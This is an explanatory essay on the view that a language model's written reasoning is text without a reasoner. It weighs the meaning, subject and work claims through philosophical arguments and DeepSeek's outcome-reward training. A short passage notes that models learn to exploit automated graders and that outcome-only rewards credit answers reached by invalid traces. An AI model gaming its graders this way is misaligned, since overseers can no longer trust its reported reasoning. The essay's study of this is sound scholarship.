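# The view that a language model's written reasoning is text without a reasoner

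## What does it mean to say that a reasoning trace has no reasoner?

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Engineers also call it a chain of thought, and some researchers prefer the plainer term "intermediate tokens". Since 2024, the leading AI companies have trained models, called reasoning models, to write such text before they answer. Their traces look like a person's rough work on a problem, with intermediate results, second thoughts and a conclusion. According to the no-reasoner view, a trace is only text that has the form of inference, and nobody is doing the inferring.

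Suppose a reasoning model is asked how much change Ana gets from £10 if she buys twelve pens at three for £2. It might write "Twelve pens are four threes. Four threes cost £8. So the change is £2." and then give £2 as its answer.

If a pupil had written those sentences, a teacher would learn two things from the word "so". The first is that the last sentence follows from the others and the £10 in the question, which the trace never mentions. That is true by arithmetic, whoever wrote the words. The second is that the pupil inferred the conclusion from those premises. When a language model writes the same "so", the arithmetic still holds, but it is much less clear what else a reader can learn from the word, or about whom. That depends partly on how the model came to produce it.

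### How a language model writes

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings, or weights, come from training. It does not take in words as such. A separate program cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces every token with its number in a fixed list. From the sequence so far, the model computes a probability for each token on the list as the next one:

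$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates this with "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. After "Four threes cost £8." in the trace about Ana, the token "So" may have a high probability, "Therefore" a lower one and "Walrus" almost none. The software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end. In practice, engineers store some intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but those results depend only on the text so far.

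Every draw involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens, and because each token constrains the ones after it, small early differences can grow. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) point out in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the same model can therefore give inconsistent replies to the same question on different occasions. The three sentences about the pens are one of many traces that a model could have written for Ana.

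Knowing that a system predicts tokens does not settle whether it reasons, just as a complete account of how a pupil's hand moved across the paper would not settle whether she had done the sum. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system cannot be reasoning because it only predicts tokens. Next-token prediction is the task on which engineers first train the network, and the name of that task does not describe everything the trained network does to perform it. Later stages of training also add other aims.

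### How reasoning models learn to write traces

Written reasoning began as a prompting technique. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that in 2022 researchers found models did better on simple logic and mathematics when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step thinking. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write the steps without being asked, because training has rewarded outputs that contain them.

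The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Earlier chatbots were trained this way on people's opinions about which of two replies was better. Many reasoning problems don't require such opinions, because a program can, for example, compare a mathematical answer with a known solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason the method became central to systems such as o1.

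The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full recipe. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a first version, R1-Zero, which wrote sixteen outputs for every question, each made up of a trace and a final answer. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, for putting the trace and the answer between the right markers. The procedure then scored each output against the rest of its group:

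$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of one output, $G$ is the number of outputs in the group, and $A_i$, the "advantage", measures how much better that output did than the group average. Suppose all sixteen attempts at Ana's problem use the markers correctly and four of them end in £2. The format reward is the same for every attempt, so it cancels out. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25, so each of the four gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the other twelve about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights, with limits on the size of each update, to make the tokens of the four more probable and those of the twelve less probable. After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces had become much longer.

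The procedure doesn't check whether the steps support the answer. If one of the four outputs had been "Twelve pens are five threes. Five threes cost £8. So the change is £2", it would have received the same 1.7. An output that just copied "£2" from the question, where it is the price of three pens, would also have received 1.7.

DeepSeek deliberately avoided process rewards, which score the individual steps of a model's reasoning. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model, and they had seen models learn to exploit automated graders. According to *VeriGate* (2026), step-by-step scores carry more information than a single verdict on the answer, but they usually come from another trained model, which can be biased and which the model in training can learn to fool. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, note that the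 training methods for DeepSeek's model and Kimi k1.5, another prominent model, don't use such scores.

The finished R1 was a partial exception. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-looking thinking. DeepSeek also rewarded traces for keeping to one language, because R1-Zero had tended to mix English and Chinese. For some questions, it used a safety grader that assessed the trace as well as the answer. None of these measures checks whether one step follows from another. It is harder to know how closely other companies' methods resemble DeepSeek's. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces, and OpenAI has released rewritten summaries instead.

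Researchers emphasise different consequences of the missing check. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) treats it as a freedom that lets a model find whatever traces raise its accuracy. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University stresses that, without the check, nothing guarantees that the trace is correct. The two points are compatible, because this kind of training favours traces that help to produce right answers but does not require them to be valid derivations. Whether most of the helpful traces are valid anyway is an empirical question.

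### Three claims about the word "so"

*DeepSeek-R1* contains a well-known example of a trace that seems to report an event in someone's mind. Partway through some algebra, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek's researchers presented this as the model learning to rethink. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) reply that a person may say "aha" because something has just changed inside them, whereas the only change in the model from one step to the next is that it has one more token to process. The same applies to "so". They are correct about what passes from step to step, but they leave open what the network computes to produce each token and do not specify which of several things is missing.

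Someone who denies that there is a reasoner behind Ana's trace might be making any of three claims. The meaning claim is that the words in a trace have only the meaning readers give them, so "so" is a mark that English speakers know how to interpret. The subject claim is that nothing involved in producing a trace counts as someone or something that infers, which means that nobody took the step "so" seems to indicate. The work claim is that the content of a trace's steps plays no part in producing the answer. In Ana's case, this would mean that the £2 came from somewhere other than the two sentences before it.

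People often move from one of these claims to another, but any of them can be true while the other two are false. A shop till prints "Total £8. Cash £10. Change £2." The words are ordinary English, and the total affects the change, which would have been £3 if the total had been £7. Hardly anyone thinks the till infers anything. If a language model resembles the till, the subject claim is true of it and the other two are false.

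A pupil who is quick at sums may see at a glance that the change is £2, write that down, and only then set out the steps because her teacher insists on them. Her sentences mean what they seem to mean, and she certainly inferred something, but the written steps contributed nothing to the answer. Of a model like her, only the work claim would be true. The work claim is also different from the question of faithfulness, which is how accurately a trace reports the process that produced the answer. A trace whose steps do contribute to the answer may still be unfaithful if it leaves out something else that influenced the result.

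The meaning claim is harder to isolate. A shopkeeper might work out change with pebbles, using a heap of eight for the cost of the pens. The pebbles have no meaning of their own, but she uses them to infer the answer, and a heap of seven would have led her to a different one. Something inside a language model might use the printed marks in the same way. There would then be a reasoner, and the marks would affect the result, though all their meaning would come from whoever used or read them. In this case, "what the steps say" in the work claim has to mean what a user or reader takes them to say. Someone who holds that the marks mean nothing even to the system that produces them can still accept that changing "£8" to "£7" could alter the answer, but not because of anything the marks meant to the model.

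The claims are logically independent, but one fact can still support two of them. If language models have no beliefs, they cannot intend to tell anyone anything, which supports the meaning claim, and they cannot reach beliefs by inference, which supports the subject claim. Their lack of beliefs would not support the work claim, as the example of the till shows.

### Who holds which claim

The meaning claim has the most explicit defenders. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and the communicative intent behind it, which concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained on form alone cannot learn that relation, and that people supply whatever sense they find in its output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and conclude that the outputs are literally meaningless. They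 argue that what words mean on an occasion depends partly on the intentions and beliefs of whoever produces them, and that language models have none of the right kind. They still allow that readers can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such text, so Ana could learn from a meaningless string that she is owed £2. Neither paper is specifically about traces, and Bender and Koller wrote years before reasoning models appeared, but both arguments apply to traces as much as to any other output.

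Several philosophers reject the meaning claim without attributing a mind to the model. Borg, whose position Millière and Buckner include in their survey, holds that a model's words have content through their link to the human language community, although the model lacks the kind of intentionality that agency or conscious understanding would require. On that view, the sentence "Four threes cost £8" means what it appears to mean, and the subject claim may still be true.

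Kambhampati and colleagues defend a weaker version of the work claim. They accept that models perform better when they write intermediate tokens first, but they dispute that the question and the trace together lead to the answer in some logical way, beyond changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. They set aside whether the tokens show "human-like reasoning" as too hard to pin down. Their evidence comes largely from models trained on incorrect or irrelevant traces. In their paper's title, they tell researchers to stop treating the tokens as thinking, but they conclude only that the tokens need not have any interpretable meaning, which allows that they sometimes do. This conclusion shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who thinks that the content of the steps contributes to the answer.

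This evidence does not support the subject claim. Puduppully and colleagues, including Kambhampati, say of their own results that an invalid trace does not show that no useful reasoning took place inside the model. If the work claim is right and the sentences about threes and pounds had no influence on the £2, then some other process produced it, and that process may or may not have been an inference.

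The subject claim is also the easiest to misunderstand, because "inference" has two senses. Engineers use the word for running a trained model, as opposed to training it. A language model performs inference in this sense whenever it produces text, whether or not it reasons. Philosophers use the word for the act or event of reaching a conclusion from premises, and the subject claim denies that anyone infers in this second sense. Some philosophers add further requirements. Millière and Buckner cite Boghossian's "taking condition" (2014), which requires whoever infers to take the premises to support the conclusion. They observe that if language models have no beliefs or similar attitudes, it follows directly from accounts of this kind that the models cannot reason. They add that many philosophers and cognitive scientists find such accounts too intellectual, since they exclude much of the reasoning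 that may go on unconsciously or in other animals.

That states the subject claim only conditionally, and few writers assert it outright. The philosopher Rebecca Lowe comes closest. In *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning*, she proposes putting "zombie" before every such verb applied to AI. The term comes from a philosophical thought experiment about a being that looks and behaves just like a person but has no inner life. In Lowe's view, AI produces the kind of outputs a reasoning human would, and perhaps shares some of the processes, but lacks the consciousness that reasoning in the ordinary sense requires.

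In Lowe's main thought experiment, an evil scientist takes away your self-awareness for five minutes and manipulates your brain into ordering signals so that it produces a neat set of conclusions. Lowe expects you to deny that you reasoned. She makes a similar point about a knee that jerks when a doctor taps it and hands that turn a steering wheel while the driver's attention is elsewhere. A commenter on the essay objects that these automatic movements do not isolate self-awareness, because they also lack the integration of premises and goals that people expect of reasoning. The scientist case has a related weakness, since you lose self-awareness and control of your brain at the same moment, and either loss could explain the verdict that you did not reason. Lowe also makes the moral argument that reasoning about whether to kill someone makes the killer a candidate for blame, and that loose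 talk of AI reasoning blurs this connection. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it would not show that nothing infers in the more modest case of Ana's change.

Other writers find a reasoner, or at least something like reasoning, where Lowe finds an imitation. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a model that had solved a famous open problem in mathematics "is reasoning like a human would". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more cautious and compares chains of thought to thinking out loud, in which the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. The newsletter essay *A thinking thing that is no one* credits AI with the marks of thought but finds no clear sign of a thinker, and asks whether human thoughts prove there is a thinker behind them.

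In a footnote, Lowe also raises a separate reason to accept the subject claim. She doubts that AI ever exists as an individuated thing, one that someone could pick out and count. A till or a pupil is such a thing, but the "it" that supposedly worked out Ana's change could be the stored weights, a single run of them, or the person-like character in the text.

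## Can text learned from form alone mean anything?

The meaning claim concerns only the words in Ana's trace, which we can examine regardless of what produced them. Specialists disagree more broadly about what language models understand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2022 poll of language-technology researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial way. Much of the case against that view comes from Bender and Koller's 2020 paper.

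### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller's definition of meaning relates form to communicative intent. Form is whatever anyone can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. An intent is what a speaker wants to get across, so someone who says "Open the window!" has an intent about a window. In symbols, the definition is:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

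Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people can use them to convey. A listener understands an utterance by working out the speaker's intent from the expression. A language model's training text contains expressions but no intents, so they conclude that a model cannot learn this relation from the text, however much of it there is.

Standing meaning lies between the marks and the intent, and is the part of meaning that stays the same from one use to the next. Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, gives the example of someone who is wondering about her umbrella and asks a friend whether it is raining. He answers "Yes". When she concludes that he thinks she should take the umbrella, he objects, "I didn't say that." The standing meaning of his "yes" is that it is raining. Bender treats this as only a first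 step towards working out what he wanted her to do about it.

The best-known part of the 2020 paper is a thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one of the islanders will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place. It manages small talk well. But the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus can send back "Great idea!" and little more, since it has no notion of what coconuts or ropes are. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot give her a useful answer.

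A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) built on this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about the social and environmental costs of large models. They defined a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by the probabilities with which the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". They called such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means involving chance). They explained that its output seems coherent because people interpret language by picturing the speaker's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no speaker. This account of readers is plausible, but readers do the same when the writer does have beliefs and intentions, so apparent coherence is weak evidence of meaning and doesn't settle whether the text has any.

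### Predictions that failed

In an appendix, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that the task was beyond any pure language model, which was wrong. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill cited models that solved complex quantitative problems, and later systems have solved far harder mathematical problems.

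Gyges also disputes the catapult example in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, pointing out that models trained only on text can explain how to build one. The paper describes a test of an early version of GPT-4 that was apparently trained without images. Researchers asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed arranging the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book and laying the laptop on top of them. Such a system might also give useful advice to the islander facing a bear.

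Either text holds more information about the world than Bender and Koller allowed, or a system can answer these questions without grasping any meaning. Bender prefers the second explanation. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a model only reproduces the distribution of word forms, and that the people who test it interpret the result as reasoning. She went further in a lecture covered by The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, saying that when the output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared a model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a random stock reply to any question.

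The comparison is hard to sustain because answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right about once in a thousand attempts, whereas R1-Zero got most of them right. Bender's remark can also be read more mildly, to mean that next-token training isn't designed to produce truth, so any truth in the output is a by-product. That is a fair description of GPT-2 but not of R1-Zero, whose rewards depended on right answers.

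Her more cautious point, that good performance need not show a grasp of meaning, still stands. But if passing a test can't show that meaning is present, failing one can't show that it is absent. The coconut and bear examples then no longer support the argument, which rests entirely on the definition of meaning. Gyges calls this circular, because defining meaning as a link to something outside language already rules out learning it from training data that is only language.

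That is slightly unfair, since the argument also needs the premise that nobody could recover intents from form. But that premise is open to challenge. Piantadosi and Hill observe that people's concepts produced the text, so a learner might work back from the text to the concepts, as astronomers worked back from the moon's movements to gravity. Gyges cites similar evidence from Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that networks trained on text and networks trained on images develop similar internal representations, and that the similarity increases as the networks grow. This would be a strange coincidence if text models picked up only surface patterns of words. However, similar structure doesn't settle what the representations refer to, just as a map can match a town's layout without anyone having settled which town it represents.

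### Pictures, unit tests and right answers

Bender and Koller's argument is about learning from form alone. In their example, a model trained only on Java code has no access to what the programs do. If the code comes with unit tests, which run a piece of a program and check its output, the model has "a weak form of interaction data", and they grant that it could conceivably learn what Java means. Gyges argues that this exception now covers all leading models, because companies train them on images as well as text and reward them for passing tests and getting answers right. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) says that researchers coined the parrot label for plain next-token predictors, and that current systems are nothing like them.

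How much the extra training helps depends on the word. Photographs connect "pen" with the look of pens, and unit tests connect "sort" with lists in order. The reward in Ana's problem, for matching a stored answer, provides much less information and teaches the model nothing about physical objects such as pens. Still, it connects the question to a right answer rather than a likely continuation. Since people can't see the number four either, this may be much of what there is to learn about a word like "four".

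Training on pictures and rewards doesn't give a model communicative intent. In a footnote making a related point, Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote that steering a model towards chosen topics or styles is different from intending to communicate. They suggested that one way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output. Pictures and rewards don't make a model accountable to anyone. But if accountability is the test, it doesn't matter whether the training data was all form. The argument from form no longer applies to the models that write traces, and the remaining argument is about intention, which someone could make about a model trained on anything.

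### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye make that argument in detail. Their first premise is that the meaning of words depends on the intentions and beliefs of whoever produces them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the word "bat". Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally take her to be saying so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was not true. If that is right, Sita's intention fixed the meaning of "bat" even though all her listeners preferred the other reading. The speaker's intention would also fix who "she" and "her" refer to in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", where either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses. It would likewise fix the standard of height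 in "Malik is quite tall", which is true of a five-year-old of 130 centimetres only if the speaker is comparing him with other children.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument, since not every word is ambiguous. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, and a given string could mean different things in infinitely many possible languages. Conventions narrow the choice, but they differ from place to place. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto and about a car in London. A speaker therefore has to follow one set of conventions, which requires some beliefs about what her words mean and some intention to use them accordingly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean implicit attitudes, which show up in how a person behaves and which she may be unable to put into words.

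The cases about Sita convincingly show that an intention can determine which of a sentence's existing English meanings applies. It is a much larger claim that when nobody chooses a meaning, the sentence has none at all, rather than two standing meanings and nothing to decide between them. The general argument supports that claim only if conventions can attach to a string solely through the attitudes of its producer.

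The word "pens" in Ana's trace is ambiguous, because it can also mean enclosures for sheep. The question settles which meaning applies, because the person who wrote it meant writing pens. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss "tall", they set aside output that is "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". Almost all of a reasoning trace depends on a prompt in this way. They had no reason to set such output aside unless a model can piggy-back on a prompt without intentions of its own. But if it can, the prompt writer's intention is sometimes enough to give the model's words meaning, and their conclusion doesn't apply to much of the trace.

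### One word, many vectors

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is that language models lack even implicit attitudes of the right kind. A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and they support the premise partly by claiming that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or a piece of equipment. If that vector caused the model to output "bat", nothing in the cause would determine which of the two the word meant.

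That is true only of the first step. The model looks up each token in a table, and the table does have a single entry for "bat". But the vectors then go through many layers of a network called a transformer. In each layer, a process called attention adds to every vector a weighted mixture of information from its own position and those before it. In simplified form:

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i + \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j$$

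Here $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$, $W$ is a matrix that the model learned in training, and $\alpha_{ij}$ determines how much position $j$ contributes to position $i$. The model calculates each $\alpha_{ij}$ from the vectors for the text it is processing. The vector for "bat" therefore starts out the same in "a furry, sleeping bat" and "a scuffed wooden bat" but differs after one layer, because it has taken in something from different preceding words.

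In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example "A bat is stuck in the window", no earlier text indicates whether "bat" means the animal or the club, so the model's vector at that word has to leave both readings open. In another of their examples, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye maintain that there is no fact about what "bat" means in this reply, and that readers merely attribute a meaning to it. But the vectors from which the model chose the word already carried information from "mammals" and "fly", and the same information made "the ability to fly" a more likely continuation than "a rubber grip". Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Li and colleagues (2021) which suggests that models update a representation of the objects and situations in a text as it proceeds.

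Their other reasons depend less on this mistake. They object that the software that cuts text into tokens does not mark the units of meaning. That is correct, but babies don't hear gaps between words in speech either, and they learn to find the words. They also argue that training only teaches a model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has must be about correlations between tokens. This is again what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The description is also inaccurate for R1-Zero, whose rewards did not involve guessing a hidden token.

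Their most general objection would stand even if they accepted everything about attention. The different vectors for the two bats are still only vectors, which can be interpreted in endless ways. Engineers can train the same kind of network on text, proteins or the brain activity of a fish, and nothing in its arithmetic shows which one they used. But this is also true of brains. A nerve cell that responds to light and one that responds to sound both send electrical pulses, and nothing in a pulse itself shows what it is about. If some of Sita's brain states are about bats, that must be because of what causes them, how they relate to her other states or what they lead her to do. A model's states might have some of the same connections.

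Hattiangadi and Schoubye define implicit beliefs as consisting of internal units that correspond to the parts of some system and vary systematically with those parts' properties. They define implicit intentions as connections from such units to behaviour. A researcher could look for both. Pavlick, whose position *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises, thinks researchers should settle the question by studying the representations inside models instead of relying on thought experiments alone.

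### Borrowed names

According to one family of replies, a speaker can talk about a thing without knowing much about it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, contrast two ways in which the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants crawling over sand might happen to trace them, or Luke, a logic student, might text them to someone after reading only that sentence about Peano. Gödel proved the theorem, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false and describes Gödel instead. Even so, Luke has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel.

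According to externalism, the theory Mandelkern and Linzen draw from this, Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The ants belong to no such community. People who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, and so can say false things about them. The sentences in a language model's training data have the same kind of history, whether or not the model has any access to it. So seeing only strings does not prevent a model's words from referring. For them to refer, the model would have to belong to the speech community, which Mandelkern and Linzen consider likely on the face of it but not proved.

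Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a point from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism. Suppose someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to her pet aardvark. When she calls the aardvark "Napoleon", the name no longer refers to the emperor. To borrow a reference, then, a speaker must intend to use the word as others have used it. Mandelkern and Linzen had already allowed that some thin, implicit intention of this sort may be necessary. They warn against requiring more of a model than of a child, who can refer to things without a clear idea of a speech community. Both sides agree that a speaker may need such an intention, but disagree about whether a language model can have one.

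The aardvark example doesn't clearly show a difference between a model and a person. A user can tell a chatbot about an aardvark called Napoleon and then ask about its diet and about the battle of Waterloo, and the chatbot will usually keep the two apart. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a person who renames her pet acquires a second concept, which explains her new uses of the old name. In a model, different context-dependent vectors would explain the different uses. They would reply that vectors aren't concepts, but that reply doesn't depend on the example, and it returns to the disagreement about what makes an internal state represent something.

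In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drop the requirement of an intention. They think that theories of reference are too closely modelled on human beings. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye report their proposal, a system's word can denote the dominant causal source of the information the system received in training. If Peano is the main source of the information attached to the name "Peano" in the training data, the word denotes him, even if most of that information is false.

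Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has one vector for the name. They argue that either the name has no dominant source, or its source is a famous boxer and a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. Their appeal to a single vector fails here as it did for "bat". But there is a real difficulty if the customer never appeared in the training data, as he may not have. Ana, too, first appears in the question, and a theory based only on training can't explain how a trace could be about her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply that everything has causes, but few things represent their causes. Smoke, for example, has a dominant causal source but doesn't mean anything in the way that a sentence does. Cappelen and Dever need to explain what makes a vector more than an effect.

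For most of the words in Ana's trace, Mandelkern and Linzen's version is enough. "Pens", "cost" and "change" have long histories in English, and if a model can inherit them, "Four threes cost £8" has its ordinary standing meaning and the meaning claim is false. But their thesis is only about the words. It leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything, since a word can refer even when its producer does not.

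### "And", "so" and a logic gate

Piantadosi and Hill question whether meaning depends on reference. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meanings but refer to no object. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like, since people can imagine stamps that are made of glass or bigger than a house. It depends on someone paying for a stamp and attaching it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, and reference is an optional part of its role. A model might learn these relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill cite one finding that a model trained only on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, and another that a few examples are enough to align a model's structure with real perceptions. They claim that models have some, but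 not all, of what makes up human meaning.

Logical words suit the theory best. For a conceptual role theorist, meaning *and* by "and" consists in being disposed to infer "A and B" from "A" and "B", and to infer either part from "A and B". A language model's output mostly conforms to these rules, so its "and" should mean *and*.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant both the theory and the conformity, and still deny the conclusion. Their counterexample is an AND-gate, an electronic component whose output is high only if both of its inputs are high. The gate has the same structure as the rules, but its two states may stand for true and false, for bright and dim, or for nothing. It's possible to press this further than they do. If high voltage stands for true, the gate computes "and". If low voltage stands for true, the same gate computes "or":

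| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High is true | Low is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true and true: true | false or false: false |
| high | low | low | true and false: false | false or true: true |
| low | high | low | false and true: false | true or false: true |
| low | low | low | false and false: false | true or true: true |

The component fits both columns equally well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that "and" in a model's output expresses conjunction only if the strings on either side of it express propositions, meaning claims that can be true or false. They have already argued that the outputs express no propositions, so they conclude that "and" expresses nothing.

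Their conclusion therefore depends on the earlier argument about intentions, and someone who wasn't persuaded by that argument has no new reason to accept it. But the gate does show independently that a pattern of transitions is not enough for meaning. A conceptual role theorist also has to explain what makes one of the gate's two states count as accepting a claim. When people accept a claim, it affects what they do, and a gate has nothing comparable. A language model is somewhere in between, because what it writes early in a trace can affect its answer, and training has rewarded some answers as correct. Piantadosi and Hill would also object to judging one word by itself, since their theory gives meaning to a whole network of concepts. A larger network leaves less room for reinterpretation than a single gate does, though it is hard to say how much less.

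The "so" in Ana's trace is a harder case than "and", because no table of this kind could define it. "Ana bought pens, so four threes are twelve" joins two truths but is still a bad inference. The role of "so" is to introduce a claim supported by what came before. A model would conform to that role if it continued "Four threes cost £8" with "So the change is £2", and "Four threes cost £7" with "So the change is £3".

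A circuit that subtracts from ten would show the same pattern. It turns an eight into a two and a seven into a three, and no part of it means *so*. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasoning, the "so" in the trace doesn't mean *so* either, unless the sentences around it mean something about a cost and about change. That seems right. But if those sentences get a standing meaning from the history of English, nothing further prevents "so" from having one too, and the trace then means that the amount of change follows from the cost.

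But a pupil who writes "so" also presents herself as drawing the conclusion, and the word's standing meaning can't supply that. A card on a shop rack that reads "I love you" has a standing meaning, although nobody has yet used it to tell anyone anything.

### What the octopus could still do

If all these replies fail and the meaning claim is true, how much of the subject claim follows depends on why the meaning claim is true.

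If Bender and Koller are right, the words in a trace lack meaning because the model never learned to connect them with intents. But their own story contains a counterexample to the view that such text has no reasoner. The octopus reasons without understanding a word. It detects patterns, works out what an islander would say next and decides to cut the cable, and Bender still describes it as "an intelligent learner" in her 2026 lecture. If a language model were like the octopus, there would be a reasoner behind Ana's trace.

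Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument comes closer, because a system with no beliefs could not reach one by inference. But they say only that any implicit beliefs language models have are about statistical correlations between tokens, and a system with such beliefs could still make inferences. From "Four threes cost £8." it might conclude that "So" is a likely next token. It would then be reasoning about tokens, while its output appeared to be about money.

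So their argument could establish at most that nobody inferred that Ana's change is £2. This is narrower than the subject claim, though it may be all that many defenders of the no-reasoner view want. Even this conclusion requires that nothing inside the model stands for the cost or the change. To find out whether anything does, researchers would need a theory of what makes an internal state stand for eight pounds, and would need to examine the network. The printed marks could be meaningless either way, like the pebbles in the shopkeeper's heap.

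## Can a text contain an argument that nobody made?

Suppose the sentences in Ana's trace mean what they appear to mean. A defender of the no-reasoner view then has to explain how the trace can have premises, a "so" and a conclusion when nobody drew the conclusion. "Argument" can refer to a structure, made up of premises and a conclusion that they may or may not support, or to the event of inferring that conclusion. Whether a text can have the structure without the event depends partly on whether a text needs an author.

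### Marks in the sand

Hilary Putnam opens *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant whose trail across sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not intend to depict anyone, and Putnam expects most people to agree that it has not drawn him. He thinks the same would hold if the trail had spelled out Churchill's name.

Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels tell a similar story in "Against Theory" (1982), an essay on literary criticism. Someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. A wave washes up and leaves the second stanza below it. The walker can suppose that some agent wrote the lines, perhaps a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or she can attribute them to something like erosion. Knapp and Michaels say that if she decides on erosion, she has found out that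 the marks were only "accidental likenesses of language" and had never been words.

Knapp and Michaels's reason is that they take a text's meaning and its author's intention to be the same thing, so marks without an intention have no meaning to interpret. Other critics treat the intention as evidence for the meaning, or as something to add to it. Knapp and Michaels apply their view to machines too, so the question "Can computers speak?" becomes whether computers can have intentions, which is an empirical matter. *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech*, an essay in their defence, says the answer still seems to be no.

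The literary theorist Toril Moi objects that she recognises the words in the sand as words, and even as a poem, and cannot see how to turn them back into mere marks. The essay replies that by reading the lines she has already treated them as intended by someone. That may be so, but she could be mistaken. A walker who learns that a wave left the lines can still say that the second stanza describes a woman who no longer moves, hears or sees. This is the poem's standing meaning, which belongs to the sentences whatever produced them. But she should stop believing that somebody told her so. If the waves had left Ana's three sentences instead, the walker could still check whether the change was £2, but she would have no reason to think that anyone had worked it out.

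The waves, like the ants in Mandelkern and Linzen's example, also lack the connection to English speakers that a language model has through its training data.

### Pretending that someone spoke

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with Knapp and Michaels about the sand, and they explain why people read such marks anyway. In their version of Putnam's story, an ant's trail looks like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita comes across the trail and automatically reads it. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, and she reads "bat" in whichever sense comes to mind. If pressed, she will agree that the trail itself means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she supplies "ersatz meaning", and they think the outputs of language models have only this kind of meaning.

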